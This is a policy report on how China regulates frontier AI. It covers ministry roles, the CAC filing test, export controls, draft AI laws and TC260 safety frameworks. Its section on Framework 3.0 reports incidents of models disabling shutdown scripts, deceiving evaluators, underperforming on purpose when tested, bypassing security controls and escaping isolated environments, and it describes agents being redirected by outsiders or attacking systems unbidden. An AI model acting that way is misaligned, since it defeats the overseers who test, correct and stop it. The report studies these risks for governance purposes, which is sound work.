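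The two bodies could use funding to make some developers cooperate. MOST could make safety testing a condition of grants for AI research, and the CSTC could do the same for the major national projects it chooses. This would work well with universities and state laboratories, but not with companies that pay for their own training runs.

MOST has more scientific expertise than most ministries, and Sheehan considers it the best counterpart for American officials who want to discuss where AI is heading and its long-term effects. The vice-minister it sent to the 2023 AI summit in Britain was a former AI scientist. However, testing a model for biological or cyber risks also requires specialized staff, secure computers and regular access to unreleased systems, none of which the ethics measures give MOST.

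### Why they might not

People in China have told Sheehan that MOST is now supposed to be "the OSTP of China", a reference to the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, which advises the president and does not regulate companies. MOST has more say over funding than OSTP does, but the comparison suggests that MOST's own officials see it mainly as an adviser. Sheehan describes MOST's role in AI regulation since 2023 as largely indirect.

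To become a regulator, MOST would need inspectors, penalties that a large company would take seriously, and legal authority to order a company to hand over a model. The ethics rules provide little of this. For penalties, the 2026 measures refer to existing laws on cybersecurity, data, personal information and scientific progress. MOST could ask for new powers, but it would be doing so soon after a reorganization took away much of its routine administrative work.

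The CSTC's purpose is a further difficulty. Naughton and colleagues cite Sui Jigang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, who said that to get difficult technologies built, a body in this position needs "sufficient political authority to mobilize diverse resources". The CSTC could use the same authority to organize a national programme of safety research, which would suit its methods well, and in principle to stop a dangerous project. Deciding against a release would be harder, since the commission might have chosen and funded the project itself.

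MOST also shows little sign of seeking the role. In July 2026 *Science and Technology Daily*, the ministry's newspaper, published a commentary on making technology safe and controllable. The commentary acknowledged that China had no dedicated law on AI safety supervision and called for clearer boundaries between departments, with regular arrangements for sharing information, discussing risks and handling emergencies. It did not propose that MOST take charge, and the dangers it listed were discrimination by algorithms, job losses and leaks of private data. The government used an NDRC press conference in November 2026 to announce that it would speed up work on a comprehensive AI law, Caixin reported.

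### Two precedents: nuclear safety and genetic resources

China has twice given a science ministry the power to license risky activities, and both times it later moved the power elsewhere.

In 1984 the State Council set up the National Nuclear Safety Administration under the State Science and Technology Commission, a government body that became MOST in 1998. Regulations issued in 1986 gave the administration the power to license civilian nuclear facilities, inspect them and order operators to stop dangerous work. In the 1998 government reorganization, the leadership moved it to the State Environmental Protection Administration. The Ministry of Ecology and Environment now regulates nuclear safety, still under the name National Nuclear Safety Administration.

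An agency under the science commission regulated nuclear safety for 14 years, with a clear legal mandate and its own inspectors. This answers one objection to MOST, that a science body cannot regulate. But the agency also had some distance from the ministry developing nuclear power. The CSTC would not have that distance from AI development, because its main job is to promote advanced technology.

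The second precedent concerns human genetic resources, meaning samples such as blood and tissue and the genetic data derived from them. From 1998, MOST and the health ministry jointly controlled their use in research with foreign partners. State Council regulations that took effect in July 2019 put MOST in charge nationally. Researchers needed its approval for several kinds of work, and it could fine violators. After the 2023 reorganization, this role went to the National Health Commission, and the regulations were amended to reflect the change from May 2024.

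This case is more recent and is stronger evidence against MOST as the overseer. The ministry already had a working system of approvals and penalties in a sensitive field, and the leadership took it away in the same round of reforms that made MOST the CSTC's office. The removal fits the wider plan to free the ministry from routine administration. Giving it a new licensing system for AI would reverse that plan.

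AI ethics review has followed a similar course, but faster. MOST issued the general measures in September 2023, and within two years MIIT was drafting the version for AI. In all three fields, a science body helped build the system and another ministry later took over much of the work. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and none of the transfers shows that MOST had done the job badly. The 1998 and 2023 moves were part of much larger reorganizations.

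The precedents are also a poor guide to how AI oversight would work. A nuclear plant takes years to build and cannot be moved, so an inspector has time to find a fault and order repairs. Controls on genetic samples mostly govern who may use them and whether they may leave the country. A regulator can act on an open-weight model only before the developer publishes it, and needs staff who can recognize a dangerous capability that the developer may have missed.

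## What legal power do regulators have over a frontier model today?

The CAC can block a generative AI service from launching to the public in China, and no other regulator routinely assesses AI models before launch. But its power depends on a company offering a service, so a developer can train a frontier model and use it internally without applying to the CAC. According to several leading Chinese legal experts, the developer can also publish the model's weights (its trained parameters) without applying. In autumn 2026 the government proposed export controls on some AI technologies and promised faster work on a comprehensive AI law. Both were still plans in early December, apart from a duty to register certain exports.

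| Instrument | Status in early December 2026 | Power over a frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm registration rules | In force since March 2022 | CAC can demand basic information and fine companies that do not register |
| Interim Measures on generative AI | In force since August 2023 | CAC can withhold a filing from a public service, inspect the service or suspend it |
| National Emergency Response Plan | Issued February 2025 | Lists AI security as an area to monitor |
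| Cybersecurity Law, Article 20 | In force since January 2026 | Commits the state to monitor and assess AI risks, but gives developers no new duties |
| Export registration | In force since 16 October 2026 | Companies must report certain transfers of listed technologies |
| Revised export catalogue | Draft | Would ban or restrict exports of 23 AI technologies, with automatic licences for open-source releases |
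| Comprehensive AI law | Planned | Depends on the text |

### The CAC's mandate

The CAC's political backing comes from its role as the office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, which Cai Qi took over from Xi. Sheehan calls this connection a "quite direct line to real power", and it could help the CAC in a dispute with another ministry. But the CAC's authority over companies depends on its rules, and according to Sheehan, it wrote most of its AI rules to protect existing controls on online content.

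The agency's interests have since widened, but its legal tools have changed much less. In September 2026, Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, reported that the agency had flagged loss of control and biological risks from AI.

Those tools are also fairly weak legally. The CAC's AI rules are departmental rules, the kind issued by ministries and agencies. They rank below laws passed by the National People's Congress and its Standing Committee, and below administrative regulations issued by the State Council. Under the Administrative Licensing Law, a departmental rule cannot create a new licence, and under the Administrative Penalty Law it can set only modest fines. For anything stronger, the CAC has to rely on a higher law or get a new one.

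### Registering an algorithm

The older of the CAC's two main procedures comes from its 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose the videos, posts or products a user sees. A company must register if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities". The phrase covers services that let people spread views or organize, and in practice regulators apply it to chatbots open to the public.

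The company must register online within ten working days of launching the service. It gives its name, the type of service, the field of use, the type of algorithm, a self-assessment report on the algorithm, and a description for publication. Officials then have 30 working days to issue a registration number or explain why the application is incomplete. If a company fails to register, the CAC can warn it and order it to correct the problem. In serious cases, or if the company refuses, the CAC can suspend updates to the service and fine the company 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (at most about $14,000).

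Under these rules, a company can register a service that is already running. The CAC learns from the registration which algorithms are in use and who is responsible for them, but the procedure was not designed to reveal what a model can do.

### Filing a generative AI service

The second procedure is stricter. It rests on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the CAC issued with six other bodies, including the NDRC, MOST and MIIT. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, describe them as China's first comprehensive regulation of generative AI for the public. Under Article 17, a provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilize people must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. From this short article the CAC developed a separate filing for generative AI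 services, which a company must complete before launch. It usually works as follows:

1. The company works out which procedure applies. If it trained or substantially adapted the model, it needs a full filing. If it only connects its app to a model that another company has already filed, it goes through a simpler registration with the provincial cyberspace office.
2. The company tests the model, or hires a testing body to do so. The tests follow a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which covers 31 risks and sets pass marks.
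3. It sends the provincial office an application form, the security assessment, the user agreement, the rules it gave to people labelling its data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
4. The provincial office checks the documents, tries out the service and passes the application to the national CAC, which carries out its own review.
5. If the CAC is satisfied, it adds the service to a public list and gives it a filing number. The company can then open the service.

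The CAC can refuse a service that fails the tests or has inadequate documents, although officials often ask for changes and let the company try again. The substantive criteria come mainly from Article 4. As Zhang and colleagues summarize them, a provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, deals fairly in business, respects individual rights, and is adequately transparent and reliable.

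None of these criteria directly addresses dangerous capabilities. Article 4 does also prohibit content that endangers national security or promotes terrorism, so a chatbot that readily explained how to attack a power grid should fail. But the company could fix this by training the chatbot to refuse such requests, which gives little protection if the company also publishes the model's weights.

The filing works much like a licence, although a departmental rule cannot formally create one. This legal limit matters little while the CAC applies published criteria that companies know how to meet. The legal basis would be harder to defend if the CAC rejected a major company's service because of a biological risk that neither the Measures nor the standard mentioned. The company would be unlikely to sue its main regulator, but it could complain to MIIT or the NDRC, both of which signed the Measures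 and want the industry to grow.

### Inspections and penalties

Article 19 gives regulators their strongest legal basis for examining a model. Authorities can inspect a generative AI service, and the provider must explain the source, size and labelling of its training data and how the algorithm works. The provider must also give necessary technical and data support. A determined inspector might use this last duty to request special access for testing. But the article does not mention access to a model's weights, to a version without safety training, or to the computing power that a serious test would need.

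Under Article 21, authorities first apply the penalties in other laws, including the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the Personal Information Protection Law. Where those laws have no suitable provision, authorities can issue a warning, criticize the company publicly or order it to correct the problem within a set time. If the company refuses, or the case is serious, they can suspend the service. The CAC's April 2023 draft would have added fines of up to 100,000 yuan, but the final version dropped them.

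Suspension is a strong sanction against a company that earns its money from a chatbot, but a weak one against a company that has already published its model's weights.

### Where the filing rules stop

Article 2 applies the Measures to services for the public in mainland China. It expressly excludes companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI but have not "provided generative AI services to the public" there. Another article's definition of providers includes those that offer a model through a programming interface, so a company cannot avoid the rules just by having someone else run the chat service.

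The exclusion exempts the months when a developer trains a model, tests it and uses it in its own research. During that time, thieves could steal the weights, or the model could act outside its developers' control on the company's own systems. The ethics rules apply to research, but the CAC might not hear of the model until the company wants to offer it to customers.

The Measures do not mention open weights, so their status is less certain. A group of Chinese legal and industry experts argued in the journal *Science* that China's rules focus on service providers and exempt both research and the open-sourcing of models, as AI Safety in China reported in late 2025. The group included Zhou Hui and Zhang Linghan, the lead drafters of two unofficial AI laws, along with Fu Hongyu of Alibaba and Wu Shaoqing of DeepSeek. They know the rules well, but Alibaba and DeepSeek both publish open-weight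 models and benefit from this reading. The group also warned of "extreme risks" from the misuse of open models and recommended more caution with frontier ones.

In practice, the CAC still reviews many open-weight models, because their developers often run chatbots in China too. Any other company that uses downloaded weights to build a public service there must also go through CAC review. But the Measures don't require a developer to wait for that review before publishing the weights. The company in the power-grid example could release its model first and submit a chatbot for review later, or never offer one.

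A Chinese regulator can also act without a clear legal basis. Officials regularly summon executives for talks, and a company that needs the CAC's approval for its next product has good reason to listen. A quiet request to delay a release might well succeed. But officials would have to know beforehand that the model was dangerous and about to be released, and the Measures do not require a developer to report either fact.

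Webster (2026) concludes in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing has yet to decide how to balance openness and security in AI. Webster points out that Xi called in July 2026 for more open-source AI and, in the same speech, for AI to be secure and controllable. The Interim Measures similarly call for "equal emphasis on development and security". Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says Beijing may introduce "tiered governance", which would presumably treat riskier models more strictly.

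Newer CAC rules have not extended testing to severe risks. In April 2026 the CAC and four other agencies issued a regulation on AI companions, which took effect on 15 July. According to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* (2026), it bans virtual partners for minors, requires parental consent for users under 14 and obliges providers to intervene when a user is in danger. These duties concern how a service treats its users. TC260 published a report that spring proposing eight new standards for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, but the report has no legal force.

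### The amended Cybersecurity Law

The legislature revised the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, and the new version took effect on 1 January 2026. Article 20, the law's first provision on AI, commits the state to supporting AI research and the supply of data and computing power, improving ethical norms, and strengthening risk monitoring, assessment and safety oversight. It also encourages the use of AI in cybersecurity.

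Article 20 assigns all of these tasks to the state. AI Safety in China notes that the article belongs to a chapter on supporting and promoting cybersecurity and creates no binding obligations for developers. The CAC therefore cannot fine a company for violating it.

The revision also raised the maximum fine for the most serious violations of the law to 10 million yuan. A company could face this fine for failing to protect an important network or remove banned content, but not merely for publishing a model that someone else later used in an attack.

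A ministry that wanted AI tested for severe risks would still have to write the rules, but it could now cite Article 20, which puts a call for risk assessment in national law. This is a better starting point than the Interim Measures, which focus on public services.

### AI in emergency planning

Xi told a Politburo study session in April 2025 that China should build systems for technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response in AI. Two months earlier, the new National Emergency Response Plan listed "artificial intelligence security" alongside earthquakes, infectious diseases and network data security as areas for monitoring and prevention. Zhang and colleagues take the list as a sign that the authorities are seriously considering catastrophes caused by AI, meaning events that would kill dozens of people or cause billions of dollars in damage.

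That may read too much into the list, which would also fit a government worried about outages and rumours. TC260's September 2025 guidelines on emergencies in generative AI services lend some support to this narrower reading. They divide incidents into four levels of severity. AI Safety in China gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of the top level, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of the second. The guidelines briefly mention AI-driven cyberattacks but do not mention biological weapons or loss of control.

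TC260's guidelines are recommendations, but they describe a workable procedure. Providers should prepare response teams, hold drills, monitor the model's inputs and outputs, suspend or retrain a model when something goes wrong, and report significant incidents to regulators. A company that followed the guidelines would also be better prepared for a frontier emergency.

The Emergency Response Law, which organizes China's response to disasters of all kinds, has four phases: prevention, monitoring, response and recovery. Legislators amended it on 6 November 2026, but only to change the level of government to which one article applies. The Cybersecurity Law also allows temporary limits on network communications in a particular area during a major public security emergency, with the State Council's approval. These powers could help contain an attack that was already under way, but they do not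 cover the decision whether to release the model that made it possible.

Zhang and colleagues want the government to focus more on prevention, which they compare to requiring fire-resistant buildings instead of relying on fire escapes. They propose that regulators make developers test for catastrophic risks and adopt frontier safety policies. In such a policy, a developer names the dangerous capabilities it will test for and commits to specific safeguards if a model reaches a given threshold. They argue that these requirements would fit the first two phases of China's emergency system. Unlike the Interim Measures, the requirements would also apply before a model was offered as a public service.

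### Export controls and open releases

The closest thing to a power over open-weight releases comes from trade law. On 16 October 2026, the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and MOST proposed changes to the catalogue of technologies whose export China bans or restricts. Their joint announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), would add 40 technologies, including 23 related to large models, AI agents, computing clusters and information processing. The public had until 15 November to comment.

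Across all fields, the draft would ban 14 technologies and restrict 26. Xinhua reported that the banned technologies include AI for generating and mutating malicious code, and that AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities would be restricted. A MOFCOM spokesperson said that attackers could use the listed AI technologies against critical infrastructure, defence companies and government systems, and that the controls would help keep AI under human control. These concerns are much closer to frontier risk than the criteria for a CAC filing are.

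The effect on a model would depend on how it left the country:

| How a company takes a restricted AI technology abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Foreign users reach the model through a website, app or programming interface | Not a technology export |
| The company publishes the technology as open source | Export, with an automatic licence |
| The company runs the model on its own cloud abroad | Export, possibly with an automatic licence |
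| The company installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export, licence needed |
| The technology is already public through open source or academic papers | Outside the controls |

Under China's regulations on technology trade, MOFCOM and MOST jointly examine applications to export restricted technologies. The draft would therefore give MOST a say in some transfers of AI technology, a more direct power than it has under the ethics rules. But for open-source releases, the spokesperson promised an automatic licence, granted almost as soon as the company reports the export, so officials would learn about the release but would not normally weigh its dangers.

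A ban would be different because prohibited exports cannot be licensed. The item on malicious code seems aimed at tools built for that purpose, and it might or might not cover a general-purpose model that can also write such code. The spokesperson did not explain how the automatic licence for open-source technology would apply to anything on the banned list. If MOFCOM decided that the ban covered general-purpose models above some level of ability, it could forbid companies to publish those models' weights on the open internet. That would give the ministry a veto over some releases, but it would require a much broader interpretation than the ministry has given.

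Only the registration requirement is already in force. Until the final catalogue takes effect, companies must register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad, or come under foreign control. They decide whether their technology is on the list. On the registration form, they report the parties, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. The announcement does not require them to submit safety test results.

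The first known cases went quickly. On 22 October, six days after the announcement, a social media account linked to the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing (ChinaTechNews, 2026, *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control*). The account also said that AI companies could continue with their commercial plans (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). So far, the system has given the government a record of who is sending what abroad, and the two companies seem to have had little trouble with it.

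### The comprehensive AI law

China has no national law devoted to AI. The State Council first announced plans for one in 2023, but later legislative plans were vaguer. By late 2025, AI Safety in China judged that the law was still under consideration but not urgent. In March 2026, the justice minister, He Rong, said that the government would speed up its research on AI legislation that year, Caixin reported.

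Chinese experts disagreed about whether a unified AI law was wise. In April, two articles in state media argued that conditions were "not ripe" for one and that a detailed statute would be too rigid for such a fast-moving technology, while legal scholars were publishing in favour of a law. In July, China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026) introduced an interview with two of these scholars by saying that China intended to move faster.

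Several groups of scholars have written complete drafts. None has official status, but they show what a Chinese law could contain:

- **Chinese Academy of Social Sciences.** Zhou Hui's group published its first version in 2023. It proposed a national agency for AI and a "negative list" of risky AI products and services. Companies would need a permit from the agency to develop or provide anything on the list.
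- **China University of Political Science and Law.** Zhang Linghan and her colleagues proposed stricter duties for "critical" AI. This category would include foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products are built, once they passed certain levels of computing power, size or use.
- **Nanjing University.** Chen Kun's group released a much shorter "basic law" in April 2026, which would leave the details to later rules. It would ban certain uses of AI, such as terrorism, and put extra duties on high-risk activities.
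- **Zhejiang University.** A group there published its own draft in October 2026.

The first two drafts would come closest to frontier oversight. A permit system could let an agency block a model before release, and a threshold based on computing power could apply to a model that isn't offered to the public. The Nanjing draft defines high risk partly by capability. The capabilities it lists include spreading content widely and mobilizing society, but not helping with weapons or cyberattacks.

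In a 2025 essay, Zhou went further and argued that the State Council should be able to suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies. He called this a "safety valve" and wanted strict conditions on its use to prevent abuse. His proposal would fill the largest gap in current law, because it would apply to development as well as services. It would also put the decision above the ministries, so that neither the CAC nor MIIT could block the other. But the State Council would still need someone to tell it which model was dangerous. Zhou also acknowledged that Chinese lawyers disagreed about whether China needed a comprehensive law.

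The clearest official statement came from Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the NDRC's department for innovation and high-tech development, who said at a press conference on 3 November 2026 that the government would accelerate "foundational, comprehensive" AI legislation. According to Caixin, the government would also improve laws on data, computing power and algorithms, regulate important uses of AI, and set safety standards and ethical norms for the whole life cycle of AI systems.

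If those life-cycle standards became binding, they could apply to training and internal use, which the Interim Measures do not cover. Wang also said that developers and operators should disclose safety risks, incidents and vulnerabilities, according to the Chinese news site ifeng. A legal duty to do so could give regulators the early warning they now lack, especially if it covered unreleased models. In the reported remarks, Wang did not say whether disclosure should extend to those models.

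Other parts of the announcement were meant to reassure companies. The government would give them transition periods and guidance, and set up regulatory sandboxes, in which companies can test products under supervision with some rules relaxed. Ministries would regularly review the rules and revise outdated ones. China's new five-year plan also mentions "trigger-based" regulation, which presumably means rules that start to apply when a condition is met. A dangerous capability would be a natural trigger for rules on frontier models, but officials have not publicly proposed such a trigger.

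Three days after the press conference, the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress ended its November session without adopting the domestic AI law. It passed laws on public-interest litigation, Antarctica, water and cross-border corruption, Xinhua reported. It also approved the agreement to set up the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a Shanghai-based international body that China promotes. In the published accounts of his remarks, Wang gave no date for a draft of the AI law and did not name the agency that would enforce the law.

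## How do standards bodies turn warnings about AI risk into requirements?

A warning in a Chinese standards document becomes a requirement when a regulator makes companies pass a test based on it. Regulators have done this for political content, discrimination and the labelling of AI-generated material, but not for weapons misuse or loss of control, although TC260, the committee that writes most AI safety standards, has warned about both since 2024. While the comprehensive AI law is still only planned, a new standard is probably the quickest way to change what companies must test for, because the CAC can add it to an existing procedure.

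### Who writes the standards

The Standardization Administration of China (SAC), the national standards authority, approves proposals for national standards and publishes the finished standards, while technical committees draft them. TC260, the SAC committee for cybersecurity, takes guidance from the CAC, so the regulator that runs the filing procedure also strongly influences the tests used in it.

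A second SAC body, SC42, covers AI more generally. By July 2025, SC42 and a national coordinating group had identified 280 standards for China's AI standards system, according to SESEC (2026). Government guidelines called for at least 50 new national and sector standards by 2026 and for drafters to stay close to industry. Most of this work is about making AI products function well and work together.

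MIIT set up its own committee, MIIT/TC1, in December 2024 to write sector standards on subjects including large models, data sets, testing and AI risk. CAICT, the ministry's research and testing institute, runs the secretariat. *AI Safety in China* also describes CAICT as central to national AI standards, so the institute can promote the same test through both MIIT/TC1 and TC260.

The standards bodies' responsibilities for AI risk overlap. TC260 has the strongest claim to set safety standards, because the CAC already uses its documents to decide whether a chatbot passes review. MIIT's committee has closer ties to the companies that build the models.

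### A working group with four security and industry agencies

On 20 March 2026, TC260 announced WG9, a working group for AI safety standards, and began recruiting members, as Trivium China's *China establishes dedicated working group for AI safety standards* (2026) reported. Until then, TC260 had dealt with AI mainly through a group for emerging technologies that also covered quantum computing.

Zhou Bowen, director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute that also tests models, chairs the group. According to AI Safety in China, he called for "anticipating frontier risks in advance" at its first meeting on 31 March. He also proposed that countries explore ways to recognize one another's evaluation results.

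WG9 has four vice-chairs:

| Vice-chair | Institution | Parent agency |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Zhen | CNCERT, the national cybersecurity emergency centre | CAC |
| Wei Kai | CAICT | MIIT |
| Sheng Xiaobao | Third Research Institute | Ministry of Public Security |
| Hou Yuanwei | China Information Technology Security Evaluation Center | Widely thought to be the Ministry of State Security |

WG9 is one of the few bodies that bring together a leading AI laboratory, the main AI regulator, the industry ministry and the security services, though neither MOST nor the NDRC supplied a vice-chair. It could be a good place to agree on how to test for a dangerous capability, since its leaders come from the agencies that would have to accept the result. But a working group drafts standards and cannot demand a company's model or decide whether the company may release it.

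On 4 April, TC260 published six priorities for 2026:

- security classification and grading of AI applications
- assessment of how mature a company's AI security is
- safety of services that imitate human interaction, such as AI companions
- safety of agents
- AI safety guardrails
- data security and protection of personal information

The list does not include weapons misuse or loss of control by name. Standards on agents and guardrails could cover part of both, for example by requiring that a person be able to stop an agent, but they could instead cover only leaked passwords and faulty plug-ins.

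The group has grown quickly. More than 350 people from over 200 organizations attended its plenary in Shanghai on 12 and 13 May and discussed 16 proposed national standards, according to Trivium China's *China holds major AI safety standards meeting* (2026). Concordia AI is a member. A large membership gives the drafters access to engineers who know how models fail, but it also gives companies a say in tests they will later have to pass.

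### How a document gains force

TC260 publishes several kinds of document, and a reader who looks only at the cover can easily mistake advice for an obligation.

| Type of document | AI example | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 | None |
| Technical document or practice guide | TC260-003, on generative AI services | Voluntary, though a regulator may use it |
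| Recommended national standard, marked GB/T | GB/T 45654-2025, on the same subject | Voluntary, unless a law, contract or regulator requires it |
| Mandatory national standard, marked GB | GB 45438-2025, on labelling AI-generated content | Binding |

A voluntary document can become compulsory in practice, as happened with the security requirements for generative AI. The Interim Measures required a security assessment but did not specify what a company should measure. TC260 supplied the method in February 2024 with TC260-003, *Basic Security Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Service*, a technical document that the committee could publish in its own name without waiting for the full national procedure.

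Officials reviewing filings then had a common test to apply, and companies that wanted approval had to take it. In April 2025 the national authority published GB/T 45654-2025, which replaced the technical document and took effect that November. Although the "T" marks it as a recommended standard, companies that need a filing have to follow it. A company that never offers a public service in China can ignore it.

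In this case the legal duty came before the standard. The CAC had already ordered companies to undergo an assessment, so TC260 did not have to persuade anyone that they should. A standard on biological or cyber risks could gain force in the same way if the CAC made it part of the filing, but it would still apply only to public-facing services.

### The generative AI test in numbers

TC260-003 divides its 31 risks into five groups. Eight concern content that violates "core socialist values", including calls to overthrow the political system, threats to national security, terrorism, violence and harmful falsehoods. Nine concern discrimination. Five are commercial violations, such as the theft of trade secrets, and seven are violations of personal rights, such as privacy and reputation. The last two concern inaccurate or unreliable answers, which matter most in specialized services such as medical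 advice.

A company prepares three banks of questions. The main bank should contain at least 2,000, with at least 50 for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and at least 20 for each of the others. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer. The third has at least 500 that it should answer, on subjects such as Chinese history, culture, gender and health, and is meant to detect models that refuse anything sensitive.

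Testers then draw samples from these banks and from the training data:

| What testers check | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Training data, read by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable |
| Training data, screened by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable |
| Answers to questions in the main bank | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused |
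| Questions the model should answer | 300 questions | No more than 5% refused |

The 2024 document devotes most of its test to what a model says about politics, society and groups of people. The 17 risks in its first two groups, which cover these subjects, must account for at least 850 questions in the main bank, while the other 14 risks must account for at least 280. The bank of questions that a model should refuse covers only those 17.

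The pass marks suit this purpose better than they would suit frontier risk. A model can give 100 unacceptable answers out of 1,000 and still pass. That may be tolerable for biased remarks, which each do limited harm, but one accurate set of instructions for making a pathogen could be enough for an attacker. An evaluation for biological weapons would have to measure how much the model helps an attacker, and an average across many questions is a poor measure of that.

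A tester could include a question about explosives in the terrorism category, but a refusal would still count as success, even if someone could easily remove the model's safeguards.

TC260-003 advises providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to watch for its use in writing malware or making biological or chemical weapons. But it sets no questions, samples or pass marks for these risks. The committee had therefore recognized the main frontier risks by early 2024 without including them in the test.

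### Three frameworks in three years

TC260 gave these risks more attention in its AI Safety Governance Framework, which it has issued each September since 2024. Each version lists risks, pairs them with technical countermeasures and gives guidelines for companies and users.

| | 1.0 (2024) | 2.0 (2025) | 3.0 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | A possible future danger, listed under ethics | Human control comes first among the principles for trustworthy AI | A governance principle, supported by reports of how existing models behave |
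| Weapons and other severe misuse | AI could help non-experts make weapons | Terrorists could obtain weapons knowledge through AI | Calls for shared norms on catastrophic risks and describes autonomous cyberattacks |
| Open weights | Flaws can pass from a base model to models built on it | Criminals can more easily train malicious models | Users can remove safeguards, and developers cannot repair every copy |
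| Risk grading | Introduces the idea of grading AI systems | Five levels, based on three factors | Keeps the three factors and has an appendix on grading |

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024) warned that AI might one day acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize control from humans. It listed this last among its ethical risks, after discrimination and disruption of the social order. It also warned that AI could greatly reduce the skill needed to design, make, acquire and use nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. As countermeasures, it recommended that developers keep sensitive material in these fields out of their training data and improve their ability to trace how people use their systems.

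Removing dangerous data is a reasonable precaution, but a developer can only tell whether it has worked by testing the finished model. A model may also combine harmless facts into something dangerous. Tracing works for a hosted service but largely fails for an open-weight model running on someone else's computer.

Version 2.0 went further on all four subjects. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) calls it the first authoritative Chinese discussion of the risks of open weights. Version 2.0 warned that flaws in a base model could spread to everything built on it, and that open models would help criminals train malicious ones. The only remedy it proposed was to strengthen assessment of how flaws spread, which Sheehan and Singer find unsatisfying.

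The second version warned of losing control over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. It noted that extremists might obtain this knowledge through systems that retrieve documents to use in their answers. The main countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer cite, keeping sensitive data out of training, was already in version 1.0. To address loss of control over AI, the second version proposed "circuit breakers" and "one-click control" for extreme situations, and said that humans should keep the final decision at critical stages.

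Framework 2.0 introduced a scale of five risk levels, from low to extremely serious. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the level depends on where people use the AI, how intelligent it is, and how widely they use it. The scale was meant for regulators in areas such as finance or transport, who could adapt it to their own industries.

This approach suits an AI system with a known use better than a frontier model, especially one with open weights, because a frontier model's developer cannot know at release who will use it or for what. A regulator would have to grade such a model by what it can do, and the "level of intelligence" factor is too broad for that. A model could be moderately capable overall but very good at finding software flaws.

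### What version 3.0 says about advanced models

TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) treats loss of control as a more immediate risk. According to its preface, AI already shows signs of accelerating its own progress through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help make better AI systems. The preface calls for vigilance over whether the speed and direction of this process will exceed what humans can foresee and control.

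The section on model risks is more specific. It warns that a model pursuing a goal may break rules, acquire system permissions without authorization, bypass security controls, deceive the people evaluating it, hide its real abilities or refuse instructions. A separate box describes incidents reported in the industry. Some models altered or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Others recognized they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some models trying to improve their test scores broke out of an isolated environment and entered real systems.

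TC260 concludes that such behaviour threatens the validity of safety evaluation. This should worry the CAC, because the existing filing test relies on a model's answers to sampled questions to show how it will behave later, and those answers are weaker evidence if the model can recognize a test. Chinese officials seem aware that fixed tests go out of date. A researcher at a body that helped draft the framework told CCTV News that testers should keep changing the content and scenarios as the technology develops. That would help with new dangers, but a model might still notice that it was being tested.

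The framework discusses agents at greater length and in terms closer to ordinary security engineering. It describes four groups of risks: attackers may steal an agent's credentials or exploit excessive permissions; the agent may misunderstand its goal or let an outsider redirect it; the tools it calls may contain malicious code or return false data; and someone may corrupt or steal its memory. One of the three appendices is a risk management framework for agents.

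The framework also covers cyberattacks that no person ordered. It says that an agent might decide to attack another system to complete a legitimate task, and that in serious cases this could cause widespread incidents without warning. This scenario combines loss of control and cyberattacks, which regulators often treat as separate dangers.

The principles in version 3.0 call for timely action against dangers to human survival and development, and for research into "consensus-based norms" for dealing with catastrophic risks, but they give little detail. They make promoting innovation the first priority and do not specify which findings would justify delaying a model.

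It describes risks in both closed and open models. It says that outsiders cannot easily audit the safety mechanisms of closed models, while users can remove or weaken the safeguards in open models and the developer cannot send a fix to every copy. A state television interviewer also said that the framework sets out prohibited acts for people who download and use open models, according to 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). These prohibitions would apply mainly after release, when the danger has already spread.

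### Do the frameworks predict regulation?

Sheehan and Singer think standards bodies often turn warnings about AI risk into requirements. They compare version 2.0 of TC260's framework with the AI risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is also voluntary, but expect China to turn its advice into binding standards much faster. Their main evidence is what followed version 1.0. In January 2025, four months after its release, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to carry it out, and by that autumn standards for labelling AI-generated content had taken effect.

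The framework probably did not cause the new labelling rules, which makes labelling a weaker example of a warning becoming a requirement. China had required labels on some AI-generated content since early 2023, and the CAC published its draft of the new rules on 14 September 2024, only five days after version 1.0 of the framework, so it must have been preparing them before the framework appeared. The framework was still useful as a forecast because it announced a measure that was about to become binding.

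The plan for risk grading is a better test, since no existing rule depended on it. Ten days after releasing version 2.0, TC260 invited organizations to help draft a formal grading standard. In April 2026 grading was still listed as a priority. A delay of this length is normal for a national standard, but it shows that a framework can quickly lead to a drafting project and still take a long time to change what companies do.

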